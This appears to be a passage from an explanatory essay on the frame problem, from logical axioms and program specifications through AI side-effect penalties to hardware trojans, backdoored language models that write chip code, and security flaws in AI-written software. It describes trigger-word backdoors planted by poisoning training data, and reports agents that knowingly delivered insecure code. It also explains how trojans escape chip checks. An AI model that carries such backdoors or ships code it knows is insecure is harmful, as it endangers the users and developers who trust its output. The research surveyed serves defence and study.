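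Lecture notes from York University describe the problem of writing down the axioms as solved for actions with predictable results, which excludes actions such as flipping a coin. Reasoning with the axioms can still be slow. To update its picture of the world after one action, the robot would have to work through the axioms for all 100 facts, although only 3 changed. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, treats this as a separate problem, called the inferential frame problem. His alternative represents the whole state as a single expression and changes only the parts that an action affects.

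### A bank transfer

A program's precondition and postcondition leave the same gap as the axioms about painting and moving. Suppose a bank specifies a transfer of m pounds from account a to account b like this:

```
{balance[a] = x and balance[b] = y and x ≥ m and a ≠ b}
transfer(a, b, m)
{balance[a] = x − m and balance[b] = y + m}
```

The following program meets the specification:

```
balance[a] := balance[a] − m;
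balance[b] := balance[b] + m;
log := empty
```

If the accounts hold £500 and £200 and the customer transfers £100, they end up with £400 and £300, as required, but the audit log, the bank's record of who moved what, is gone.

A specification could add that the log stays the same. But the program might also alter other customers' balances, their addresses or the interest rate, and each would need its own line. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) identifies this as the reason such specifications become long and hard to change. When the system gains a new variable, somebody has to revisit the specification of every procedure that should leave it unchanged.

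The usual repair is a modifies clause, a list of what the procedure may change:

```
modifies balance[a], balance[b]
```

Every variable that the clause leaves out must keep its value. This single line can replace thousands because the program's text gives the verifier a complete list of variables. McCarthy and Hayes had similarly considered describing actions in the world as assignments, because an assignment in a programming language changes only the variable it names. Verifiers such as Dafny check each write in the code against the clause, and would reject the bank program at its third line.

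In practice, though, a transfer should add an entry to the log. The modifies clause must then list the log, so a program that erases the log would again satisfy the specification. To rule that program out, the postcondition has to require that the new log equal the old log plus one entry. A modifies clause only lists what may change, so the rest of the specification has to define how each item may change.

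Borgida and colleagues instead adapted the idea behind Reiter's axioms. For each variable, the specification lists the procedures that can change it and the conditions under which they do. For the log, it would state that if the log has changed, a transfer, deposit or withdrawal must have taken place. Adding a variable then requires one new statement rather than revising every procedure's specification. Writing the list can also remind the author of effects that the procedures' own specifications left out.

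Objects make framing harder, because two names can refer to the same piece of data. If a program reaches the log by a second name, a verifier must detect that a write through that name changes the log. Twenty years after Borgida's team, Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, still called framing one of the most vexing open problems of verification, particularly for object-oriented programs. He proposed that nobody should write modifies clauses. His method uses a routine's postcondition to infer what the routine may change, then calculates what the code actually changes, taking account of duplicate names.

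### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the frame condition into the meaning of a triple. The notation `a ↦ 500` means that the memory cell at address a holds 500. The star in `P * R` means "and separately": P describes one part of memory, R describes another, and the parts don't overlap. For the transfer of £100, the specification becomes

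```
{a ↦ 500 * b ↦ 200} transfer {a ↦ 400 * b ↦ 300}
```

The star already implies that a and b are different addresses. A triple in this logic also holds only if the program touches no existing memory except what the precondition describes. The program that erases the log writes to a cell the precondition doesn't describe, which counts as an error, so it doesn't satisfy the triple.

This strict reading justifies the frame rule:

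```
      {P} C {Q}
  -------------------
  {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

If someone has proved the triple above the line, the one below it follows, provided that C doesn't assign to any program variable that R mentions. To show that the transfer preserves the log, let R be `log ↦ L`, where L stands for the log's present contents. The rule then gives

```
{a ↦ 500 * b ↦ 200 * log ↦ L} transfer {a ↦ 400 * b ↦ 300 * log ↦ L}
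```

R can be any statement about separate memory, so a proof about two cells also covers other customers' balances and data structures that nobody has written yet. The rule lets people verify a large program one piece at a time. Facebook engineers have used automated versions of it to analyse codebases with tens of millions of lines.

The frame rule is stricter than an ordinary modifies clause, which restricts what a program writes but lets it read anything. In separation logic, even reading a third customer's balance makes the triple invalid.

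### What "else" leaves out

A modifies clause covers the program's variables, and the frame rule covers its memory. A transfer program could satisfy both and still email the customer's balance to a stranger, fill the disk with temporary files or slow every other program on the machine. It could also take an hour, since elapsed time is part of the state only if someone models a clock.

One can enlarge the model, for example by adding a variable `sent` that holds every message the program has sent. If the modifies clause doesn't list `sent`, a program that emails anyone fails verification. This works only if every instruction that can send a message updates `sent` in the model. If a library function reaches the network in a way the model doesn't record, a program can use it to send an email and still pass. Files, clocks and other programs must each be modeled in a similar way.

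Some effects are hard to represent as variables. If the transfer system never makes a mistake, the clerk who used to check large payments may stop checking them, and the bank loses a safeguard that no memory cell represents. No program could satisfy a specification that literally forbade all change outside its list, because running any program uses electricity and warms the processor, so somebody has to decide which changes count.

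### Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

Actions have indirect effects, and the ramification problem is how to account for these without listing each one. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup comes with it. Suppose the axioms mention only that moving an object changes that object's position. Under the successor state axiom for the spoon, it would then stay in the cupboard unless the robot moved the spoon itself. Since the robot moved only the cup, the axiom wrongly implies that the spoon is still in the cupboard. Without the assumption that the listed effects are complete, the spoon's position would have been unknown.

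Programs have indirect effects too, but a verifier can expose one that the author forgot. Suppose the bank keeps a list of accounts with less than £450, and the transfer should add account a to it. If the author leaves the list out of the modifies clause, the verifier rejects the correct program, and the author notices the omission. A similar omission in the robot's axioms can go unnoticed, because no verifier compares them with a real cupboard.

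The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy and Hayes listed reasons why looking up a number and dialling it might fail, and one can always think of more. Someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, the telephone company may have printed the wrong number, or the phone system may be out of order. The York notes say that people assume no such exception holds unless they know otherwise, and ask how a machine could do the same. Brachman and Levesque's axiom for repairs makes a repair possible if and only if the object is broken and the robot has glue, so under this axiom a robot with a damaged arm could also make the repair.

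In program proofs, the unlisted conditions are assumptions that nobody wrote into the precondition. The proof of the transfer assumes that no other program changes account a after the transfer reads the balance and before it writes the new one. If another program withdraws £50 in between, the transfer overwrites the result and the £50 reappears in the account. The triple isn't false, because it doesn't cover such runs.

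### Relevance

Philosophers took the frame problem to be about something broader than axioms. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels" describes a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had a record of where the bomb was but had not worked out that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing thousands of consequences to ignore when its bomb goes off.

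Jerry Fodor asked how a program could determine which of a robot's beliefs need re-examining after an action. He called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking, and argued that no fact can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant. Hubert Dreyfus argued that listing what is relevant in each context doesn't solve the problem, because recognising the context also requires knowing which features are relevant. Drew McDermott thought the problem less serious, since people overlook consequences too and a program can update the facts it knows have changed and leave the rest alone. Fodor replied that this still leaves open which beliefs to re-examine.

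Shanahan considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved" and says the importance of the wider one depends on a person's other views. The wider problem still threatens the view that the mind works by inference over sentence-like representations. A verifier avoids Fodor's question because whoever chose the variables in the model has already judged what is relevant.

Fodor also attacked the premise that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning on the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Shanahan points out that logic can easily represent this. But whether an action changes a lot or a little depends on which properties one counts, and AI researchers must also choose which properties to count when they try to measure how much an agent changes the world.

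### Penalising side effects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues considered a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If the shortest path runs through a vase, the robot has no reason to go around it. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything that the robot should leave intact. Amodei's team therefore discussed a general penalty on change, which later researchers called an impact measure:

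```
total reward = task reward − λ × d(state, baseline)
```

Here d measures how far the state of the world is from some baseline, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. If λ is too large, the agent does nothing, and if it is too small, the agent breaks the vase. The baseline is harder to choose. Amodei's team noted that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would try to stop other people and natural processes from changing things. They suggested comparing the state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had been passive, then pointed out that passivity is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

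Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested several baselines in 2018, using small simulated worlds with conveyor belts. The table shows how three baselines can go wrong when the penalty covers any difference from them:

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Take a dish of sushi off the belt so that a person can't eat it |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Collect a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, then put it back to be smashed |
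| The result of doing nothing at this step | Open a door to go out and leave it open, because closing it is another change |

The smashed vase, like the gun that unloads itself, is an extra, unwanted change that brings the world closer to what the rule favours. The step-by-step baseline removes the incentive to smash the vase, but it also removes the agent's useful incentive to undo harm it has caused.

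The other choice is the distance d. Krakovna's team used relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Moving a vase adds little to the penalty because the agent can move it back. Breaking it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. But the average runs over the states in the model, so a vase missing from the model adds nothing to the penalty, and a vase modeled in great detail adds more than one modeled roughly. The fridgeon difficulty therefore also affects the size of the penalty.

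Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing:

```
penalty(action) = average over goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|
```

Q_i is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took the action, or did nothing, and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Surprisingly, the goals could be random. An agent that breaks things or blocks its own path tends to change its prospects for many goals at once, so the designers didn't have to list what mattered. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli moved from small grids to SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a careless move can destroy patterns the agent hasn't been told to protect. With a single randomly generated goal, their agent completed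 its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

That is encouraging evidence that a penalty can protect things nobody named, but only against effects that change the agent's own abilities. If a person's diary burns and no goal in the set involves the diary, the agent's abilities do not change and the penalty is zero.

Krakovna's team tried rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Such an agent may interfere when somebody else is about to make a task impossible, for example by eating the sushi. To correct this, the team ignored any task that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing. They proved that, in worlds without randomness, this correction removes the incentive to interfere. The default policy is again a baseline that a person has to choose.

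David Lindner and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2021 and found that a designer using any of them has to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation and the strength of the penalty. More recent work has not removed these choices. In a 2025 paper on keeping AI agents under human control, Aran Nayebi extended attainable utility preservation to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. He ranked low impact above the agent's task but below obeying people and telling them the truth, but the designer still has to choose the goals that define impact.

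In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues published an algorithm that looks for the missing information in the state a robot finds. People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before the robot arrives, so an intact vase in a busy room is evidence that they have taken care not to break it. The algorithm uses such evidence to infer what those people probably wanted. It needs a model of how people act, and it learns nothing from a room that nobody has arranged yet.

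Developers of agents that operate real computers can also limit changes more coarsely, by restricting what the agent can reach. A list of the folders it may write to and the addresses it may contact works like a modifies clause that the operating system enforces, whatever reward the agent pursues. It has the same weakness as in the bank's audit log example, because an agent that needs permission to edit a database for its job may also be able to delete the records in it.

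## How can a chip pass every test and still contain a trojan?

A modifies clause works because a program's text lists every variable that the program can change. Chip designers have a similar list, since their design files record every transistor and wire. But most of them pay another company to make the chip, and the finished chip can differ from those files. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that adds or removes functions or makes the chip less reliable. Someone can insert one at any stage from design to shipping. The usual checks are good at showing that a chip does what it should, but much weaker at showing that it does nothing else.

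### From design to silicon

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in a language such as Verilog. They call this description RTL, for register-transfer level, because it states how the values in the chip's registers, or small memory cells, change at each tick of the clock. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. Other software positions the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a drawing of the shapes on each layer of the chip. A factory, called a foundry, makes the chip from the layout. Yang, Hicks and colleagues point out in *A2* (2016) that different teams, often in different parts of the world, carry out these steps, so a dishonest engineer on any team could alter the chip.

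Each step has its own check:

| Check | What it examines | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Functional verification | The RTL | The outputs engineers expect in simulation, or properties they have written as formulas |
| Equivalence checking | The netlist | The RTL |
| Layout checks | The layout | The netlist, and the foundry's manufacturing rules |
| Post-fabrication testing | The finished chip | Outputs predicted from the design |

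Equivalence checking can cover every input. Suppose the RTL specifies (a AND b) OR (a AND c), and the synthesis program saves a gate by building a AND (b OR c). The checker feeds the same a, b and c to both versions and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. It then looks for values of a, b and c that make the XOR gate output 1. Here it could try all eight combinations. For a large circuit, a program called a SAT solver searches by logical deduction, and if it proves that no such combination exists, the two versions agree on every input. If the circuit contains registers, the checker normally pairs each register in one version with its counterpart in the other and compares the logic between them.

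Even this proof leaves some freedom, because RTL often marks outputs as "don't care" so that the synthesis program can choose whichever values make the circuit most efficient. The checker accepts any choice. In 2015, Nicole Fern and colleagues showed that an attacker could hide a trojan entirely in these choices, making a cryptographic processor leak secret data through the unspecified values. Similarly, if a secure design allows either bit as output, a program that always outputs the secret bit still refines that design.

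Post-fabrication testing looks mainly for manufacturing defects. Test engineers typically suppose that a wire is stuck at 0 or 1 and choose inputs that would reveal it. A chip with a million wires has two million such faults, and a good set of tests can cover nearly all of them. But the engineers take their list of faults from the netlist, so they have no tests for a gate that the netlist doesn't contain.

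### A trigger that tests won't reach

Most trojans in the research literature have a trigger and a payload. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the trigger as a rare condition that activates the trojan. The payload is the harmful effect that follows, and it may change what the chip computes, leak information, stop the chip from working or slow it down.

Suppose the trojan's trigger is one particular 64-bit value that the chip receives. Trying all 2^64 values (about 1.8 × 10^19) at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and ten seconds of testing at that speed would have roughly one chance in 1.8 billion of hitting the trigger. If the trigger is two particular values in a row, trying every pair would take about 10^22 years. Trying every value of a 20-bit trigger would take only about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker chooses the length, and can make the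 trigger too long to find by simply trying inputs.

This calculation doesn't apply to methods that analyze a circuit's logic instead of running it. If someone inserted the 64-bit trigger into a netlist, a solver comparing that netlist with clean RTL could find the value from the trigger's gates. Testers can also look for circuits whose removal would not have changed any test result, and in 2010 Matthew Hicks and colleagues built a tool that flagged them. A year later, Cynthia Sturton, Hicks and others designed malicious circuits that the tool did not flag.

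A complicated trigger is less likely to go off by accident, but it needs more gates, which makes it easier to see under a microscope or to notice in the chip's power use.

### A random number generator with 32 random bits

Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can predict the keys. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how a foundry could sabotage a random number generator without adding a gate or wire. They worked on a design derived from the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, and did not claim that anyone had tampered with Intel's chips. A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, which are small quantities of other elements in its silicon. Changing the dopants in some transistors can make a circuit output a fixed value whatever its input.

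The generator's last stage holds a 128-bit key and a 128-bit counter, both of which come from a physical source of randomness. It encrypts the counter with the key and outputs the result. The trojan fixes the whole key and 96 of the counter's bits at values the attacker knows. Each output then depends on only 32 random bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, and a computer can search those quickly.

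The sabotaged output still passed the randomness tests published by NIST, the American standards institute. Those tests check a stream of bits for statistical patterns, such as too many 1s, and encryption removes such patterns even from very regular input. Users of a generator need unpredictability, which depends on how many different streams the generator could have produced. Unpredictability is therefore a hyperproperty, which the statistics of one stream don't measure.

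However, a test aimed at this weakness should have caught it. If the generator has only 2^32 possible outputs, a tester who collected about 80,000 blocks of 128 bits would have a roughly even chance of seeing a repeat, because of the birthday paradox. A sound generator would practically never repeat a block. The attacker could avoid repeats by leaving more bits random, but would then have more possibilities to search.

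The generator also has a built-in self-test. It runs the generator's last stage on a fixed input, condenses 512 bits of output into a short checksum and compares that with a stored value. With the trojan, the output was wrong but the checksum was right, which is possible because many different outputs share each checksum. Checking the full output could have exposed the error, but Becker and colleagues explain that the self-test is the only functional test of this part, because giving testers more access to the generator's internal state would also give attackers more access.

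The team's other target was an encryption circuit designed to reveal nothing through its power use. They altered two gates to use different amounts of power while computing the same results as before. The circuit would pass every functional test, but its power use now revealed the secret key to someone who knew how to read it. The altered circuit still resisted many common power-analysis attacks, so a tester who tried those would have found nothing wrong.

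### A2

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan assumed, in the defenders' favor, that the RTL met its specification and that the layout was a perfect digital copy of the RTL. The attacker adds the trojan only at the foundry, in a gap between existing components.

Digital verification treats every wire as 0 or 1, but A2's trigger depends on the voltages that real wires carry. A tiny capacitor gains a little charge whenever a chosen wire switches, and the charge gradually leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. An attacker's program switches it repeatedly, and once the charge passes a threshold, the payload changes the bit that decides whether the running program has full control of the processor. The digital model has no stored charge, so neither a digital simulation nor an equivalence proof could represent the trigger. Simulating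 the voltages in an entire processor for thousands of clock cycles is impractical, so the researchers had the chip made.

The researchers put the trojan into the OR1200, an open-source processor made with a 65-nanometre process, and tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The attack worked on every chip at every temperature. They also ran five ordinary benchmark programs, each representing a different type of embedded software, at the same temperatures, and none set off the trojan. The chip used between about 16,500 and 23,700 microwatts while running these programs, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts. In simulations, the trojan itself used at most half a microwatt.

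Five programs are a much weaker test than a manufacturer would normally run. The researchers also argued from their measurements that published detection methods would fail, but didn't try those methods on their chips. Still, more thorough tests might activate the trojan without anyone noticing, because most programs behave identically with or without full privileges. Testers would have to check the privilege bit itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that a better defence would be a trusted circuit that monitors the running processor for behaviour outside its specification.

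### Comparing a chip with its drawing

A more direct method is to open the chip and inspect it. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues took thousands of electron microscope images of the lowest layers of chips from four manufacturing generations. A program then compared each standard cell, a ready-made block that performs a simple logical operation, with the layout. The team couldn't insert trojans into finished chips, so one member created 40 small differences by altering the design files, and the others looked for them without knowing where they were.

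They found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. The three they missed were all at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The program also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. Puschner considers this a very good rate, and people can check that many alarms by hand.

The A2 researchers thought visual inspection was almost hopeless because their malicious gate looks like the other 100,000 on the chip. That argument is weaker against a cell-by-cell comparison with the layout, which has no working gate at that spot. The Bochum team found all of its test changes at 65 nanometres, the size the Michigan team used for A2, but did not test A2 itself.

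Dopant trojans are harder to see because the cells keep the same shapes. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues claim that their trojans resist fine-grained optical inspection. The same year, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal dopants if the inspector removes more layers of the chip. According to Yang and colleagues, that costs an estimated 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

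Inspection destroys the chip, so nobody can use the chips that pass. If the foundry printed every chip from the same masks, which work like stencils, a clean sample is strong evidence that the others are clean too. If the foundry instead put a trojan in one chip in a hundred, an inspector who took apart ten at random would miss it about 90% of the time.

Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, tried to fix weaknesses in layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Three experts acted as attackers, repeatedly trying new trojans and new ways to insert them. The defenders had to keep the layouts realistic and break no timing or manufacturing rules. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers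 could exploit. The exercise used design files from before manufacture, so it measured how hard a trojan is to insert, but not whether someone inspecting the chip would find it.

### What each method trusts

All these methods compare a suspect object with something their users already trust, so the best method depends on where the trojan got in:

| Where the attacker inserts the trojan | What is still clean | What could expose the trojan |
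|---|---|---|
| In the RTL | The specification | Functional verification, if it reaches the trigger or the specification forbids the effect |
| During synthesis | The RTL | Equivalence checking |
| In the layout | The netlist | Comparing the layout with the netlist |
| At the foundry | The layout | Comparing images of the chip with the layout |

Other methods compare a suspect chip's power use or speed with measurements from a "golden" chip, known to be clean. Becker and colleagues question how anyone would get such a chip. Testers can measure a few chips, then take them apart and compare them with the layout, but this means trusting the layout again.

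If the trojan is in the RTL, the later checks help preserve it. The synthesis program copies the trojan into the netlist, the equivalence checker confirms that the copy is accurate, and microscope inspection confirms that the chip matches its layout. Only the first row of the table offers any protection, and a 64-bit trigger defeats testing there. Chip companies often buy parts of their designs as RTL, and may have only the supplier's own description to compare them with.

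### Has anyone found a trojan in a commercial chip?

In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a real hardware trojan and that all the examples came from academia. No case in a commercial chip has been publicly confirmed since then, though there have been several disputed ones.

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a programmable chip sold for military use. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing one and said the chip had an internal test facility. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. The alleged spy chip would have been an extra component on the board rather than a trojan inside another chip.

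In 2023, the security company Kaspersky found that attackers had gotten around the iPhone's memory protection by using hardware registers in Apple's chips that the public documentation didn't mention. Kaspersky guessed that the registers were meant for debugging or testing, or had been included by mistake.

The lack of confirmed trojans is only modest evidence that they don't exist, because few buyers take chips apart and a good trojan doesn't change the results of ordinary tests. But attackers also have reasons to avoid trojans, since software bugs are plentiful and easier to exploit, and a foundry caught sabotaging chips would probably lose its customers.

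### Hardware code from language models

Language models can now write RTL from an English description. If a model writes a trojan into the RTL, the trojan enters where later checks offer the least protection. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains why a company might use a model it has little reason to trust. Secrecy and cost can rule out large cloud models for proprietary designs, and few companies have enough clean data to train their own, so they may use a smaller model that a third party has adapted.

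A backdoored model writes normal code unless a request contains certain words. Cryptographers have shown that a trained model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test would find, but the published attacks on models that write hardware code use the simpler method of adding poisoned examples to the training data. *RTL-Breaker* (2024) chose trigger words that basic word-frequency checks would miss. Its malicious designs passed VerilogEval, a benchmark that tests generated circuits in simulation, and the paper concludes that checks of syntax and function cannot detect some payloads.

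*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model that adds an extra register when the user asks for a "security Verilog module" instead of a "Verilog module". The register stores a copy of the circuit's input, which might later leak through a side channel. It has no effect on any output, so the circuit passes all its tests. The trigger is a word in the engineer's request and appears nowhere in the chip, so testing the chip on every possible input would not trigger anything.

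The defence Yang, Hu and colleagues propose assumes that an attacker will prefer to hide the trigger in words such as "secure" or "clean", because words such as "8-bit" or "synchronous" determine what the circuit must do, and tests check that. A small model reduces the request to its functional requirements. The code generator then predicts each next word from both the full request and the reduced one, and relies more on the reduced one when the predictions differ sharply. In tests with three attacks on three code models, this cut the share of triggered requests that produced a trojan from an average of 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and 1.39% on another, and hardly affected the quality of the code. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still use an unusual combination of functional requirements as a trigger, but think this impractical because users might rarely ask for that combination.

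Rezakhani and colleagues try to repair the model itself. The company trains a small model on a limited set of examples it trusts. It then adjusts part of the suspect model to reproduce the trusted code and to bring its predictions and internal representations closer to the small model's. The company doesn't need to know the trigger. They report that this greatly reduced the attacks' success while the generated circuits stayed correct. The company still has to trust its own examples, but there are few enough to check carefully.

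Language models can also help find trojans. Xiao and colleagues used a model trained on hardware code to turn designs into lists of numbers, then trained classifiers to recognise trojans from those numbers. Their detector scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trojans found. But about 80% of the designs contained trojans, so a detector that raised an alarm every time would score about 0.89. GPT-4.1 also wrote all the trojans in the training and test sets. The score therefore shows little about how the detector would do against a person trying to avoid it, or in a company where nearly all designs are clean and false alarms would far outnumber real finds.

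### A circuit change by AlphaEvolve

AI systems also make changes to circuits that the circuits' owners want. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve describes a test on an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of Google's AI chips, which engineers had already heavily optimised. They asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing its function, and it proposed a simple rewrite of the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits.

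The sum of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in five bits. If a circuit reserves six bits for the sum, the top bit is always 0, so the designer can remove it without changing any result. An equivalence check can confirm this for all 256 pairs of inputs.

The rewrite had to pass verification of its functional correctness, and Google's chip designers confirmed it before including it in a forthcoming chip. Functional correctness was the right property to check, but it doesn't cover every effect of a circuit change. A rewrite that kept every output the same while making power use depend on secret data, like the altered gates in Becker's encryption circuit, would also have passed a purely functional check. Google's engineers had other reasons for confidence, since the rewrite was simple enough for them to read and their synthesis tools had independently found the same saving.

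## What do tests leave out when an AI writes the code?

Google's engineers could read AlphaEvolve's circuit change before they used it, and a tool could compare the old and new circuits on every input. Much AI-written software gets neither check. Someone asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, to add a feature, and the feature goes in if the project's tests pass. The tests then serve as the specification, which leaves out any property they don't check.

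### Features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes, a benchmark first published in December 2025. Its 186 tasks come from 100 open-source Python projects and cover 79 categories of security weakness. Each task is based on a security hole that programmers left in a project and later repaired. The researchers took the version of the project just before the repair, had one AI agent delete the flawed feature, and had another write a request for it that didn't mention security. The agent under test then had to write the feature again.

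Each task has two sets of tests, based on the project developers' own tests. The functional tests, 67 per task on average, check that the feature works. The security tests, three or four per task on average, check for the flaw that the developers had repaired. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed original passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

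One study tested 12 agents, combining four models with three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent wrote working code for the most tasks, 106 (57%). Only 22 of those solutions, 11.8% of all tasks, also passed the security tests, so about 79% of the working code failed them. No agent passed both sets of tests on more than 12.9% of tasks.

Zhao and colleagues infer that people who accept code once it passes the functional tests will let in a vulnerability about 80% of the time. That estimate applies only to tasks like those in the study, which all come from features that a human programmer implemented insecurely. The original human code would pass all the functional tests but none of the security tests, so the result doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people, or how often agents would make such mistakes in an ordinary feature. However, the security tests check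 for only one known flaw per task, so a solution that passes them may contain others.

All 12 agents had instructions to follow best security practices. The researchers also tried two stronger prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. One required the agent to choose the relevant weaknesses from a list before it started, and the other named the weakness the task was about.

| Prompt | Working solutions | Working and secure |
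|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even telling the agent which weakness to avoid produced only six more secure solutions. When the agent had to identify the weaknesses itself, it picked about seven per task, though there was usually only one, and it still missed the right one at least a third of the time. It also wrote 13 fewer working solutions, perhaps because it focused on security and neglected what the feature was supposed to do.

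### A password check that answers too fast

One task concerned `verify_password`, a function in Django, a framework for building websites. The function compares a typed password with the scrambled version the site has stored, and the scrambling is deliberately slow. If the username doesn't exist, Django scrambles the typed password anyway, so that the refusal takes the usual time.

Some accounts exist but have no usable password. For these, the secure version of `verify_password` does a dummy calculation before it answers "no". The version that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote answered immediately:

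| Login attempt | Answer | Time taken by the agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| The username doesn't exist | No | Long |
| The account exists and the password is wrong | No | Long |
| The account exists but has no usable password | No | Short |

An attacker can try a list of usernames and learn from the quick refusals which accounts exist, which helps with phishing. The functional tests check only the answers, and the agent's version returns the correct answer every time, so more tests of the same type would not have exposed the leak.

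In another case, an agent wrote the part of a web library that restores a user's session from a cookie. Its code read the session's start time and maximum allowed age but never compared them, so a copied cookie would still work months after it should have expired. One more test that presented an expired cookie and expected a refusal would have caught this.

### Whole applications

SusVibes tasks add one feature to an established project, whereas vibe coders often describe a whole application in ordinary language and let an agent write it, without reading much of the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They took a random sample of 200 live web applications, had AI agents audit each one in four different ways, and checked the surviving reports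 by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of high or critical severity, and found at least one in 182 of the 200 applications.

Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of applications that people had written at similar speed and with similar experience, so it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. They attribute 55.5% of the vulnerabilities to missing security rules that the user never mentioned, such as checking input before using it. Leaving out such a rule often changes nothing the user can see. They attribute another 4.2% to work that the agent put off and never finished. For example, one login page had a note in its code to add password checking later, and the live version let in anyone who typed a registered email address.

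The researchers then took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked agents using GPT-5.6 models for the same functionality. Each of eight set-ups had three attempts at every task:

| Set-up | Attempts in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| The same, asking for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
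| The same, with a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| The same, asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The last row is surprising. Based on the agents' records, Deng and colleagues think a detailed request makes an agent follow the text more literally and leaves less room for its own judgement about security. A longer specification can therefore give worse results on the properties it still leaves out. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, even though that request names no particular rule.

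The 25.7% is not evidence that newer models have improved. The researchers chose these flaws because an agent had made them once, and agents' output varies between attempts, so the original agent would probably have avoided some of them on a second try. In 90 of the 434 attempts where the flaw returned, the agent had explicitly noted the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment.

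### Is the security gap closing?

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has run newer agents on the SusVibes tasks. Many of the original repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and Endor Labs removes solutions it judges to be copied or remembered. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that this correction lowers the secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% for Claude Opus 5 and from 41.3% to 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

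| Agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, March 2026 (Endor Labs) | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, March 2026 (Endor Labs) | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
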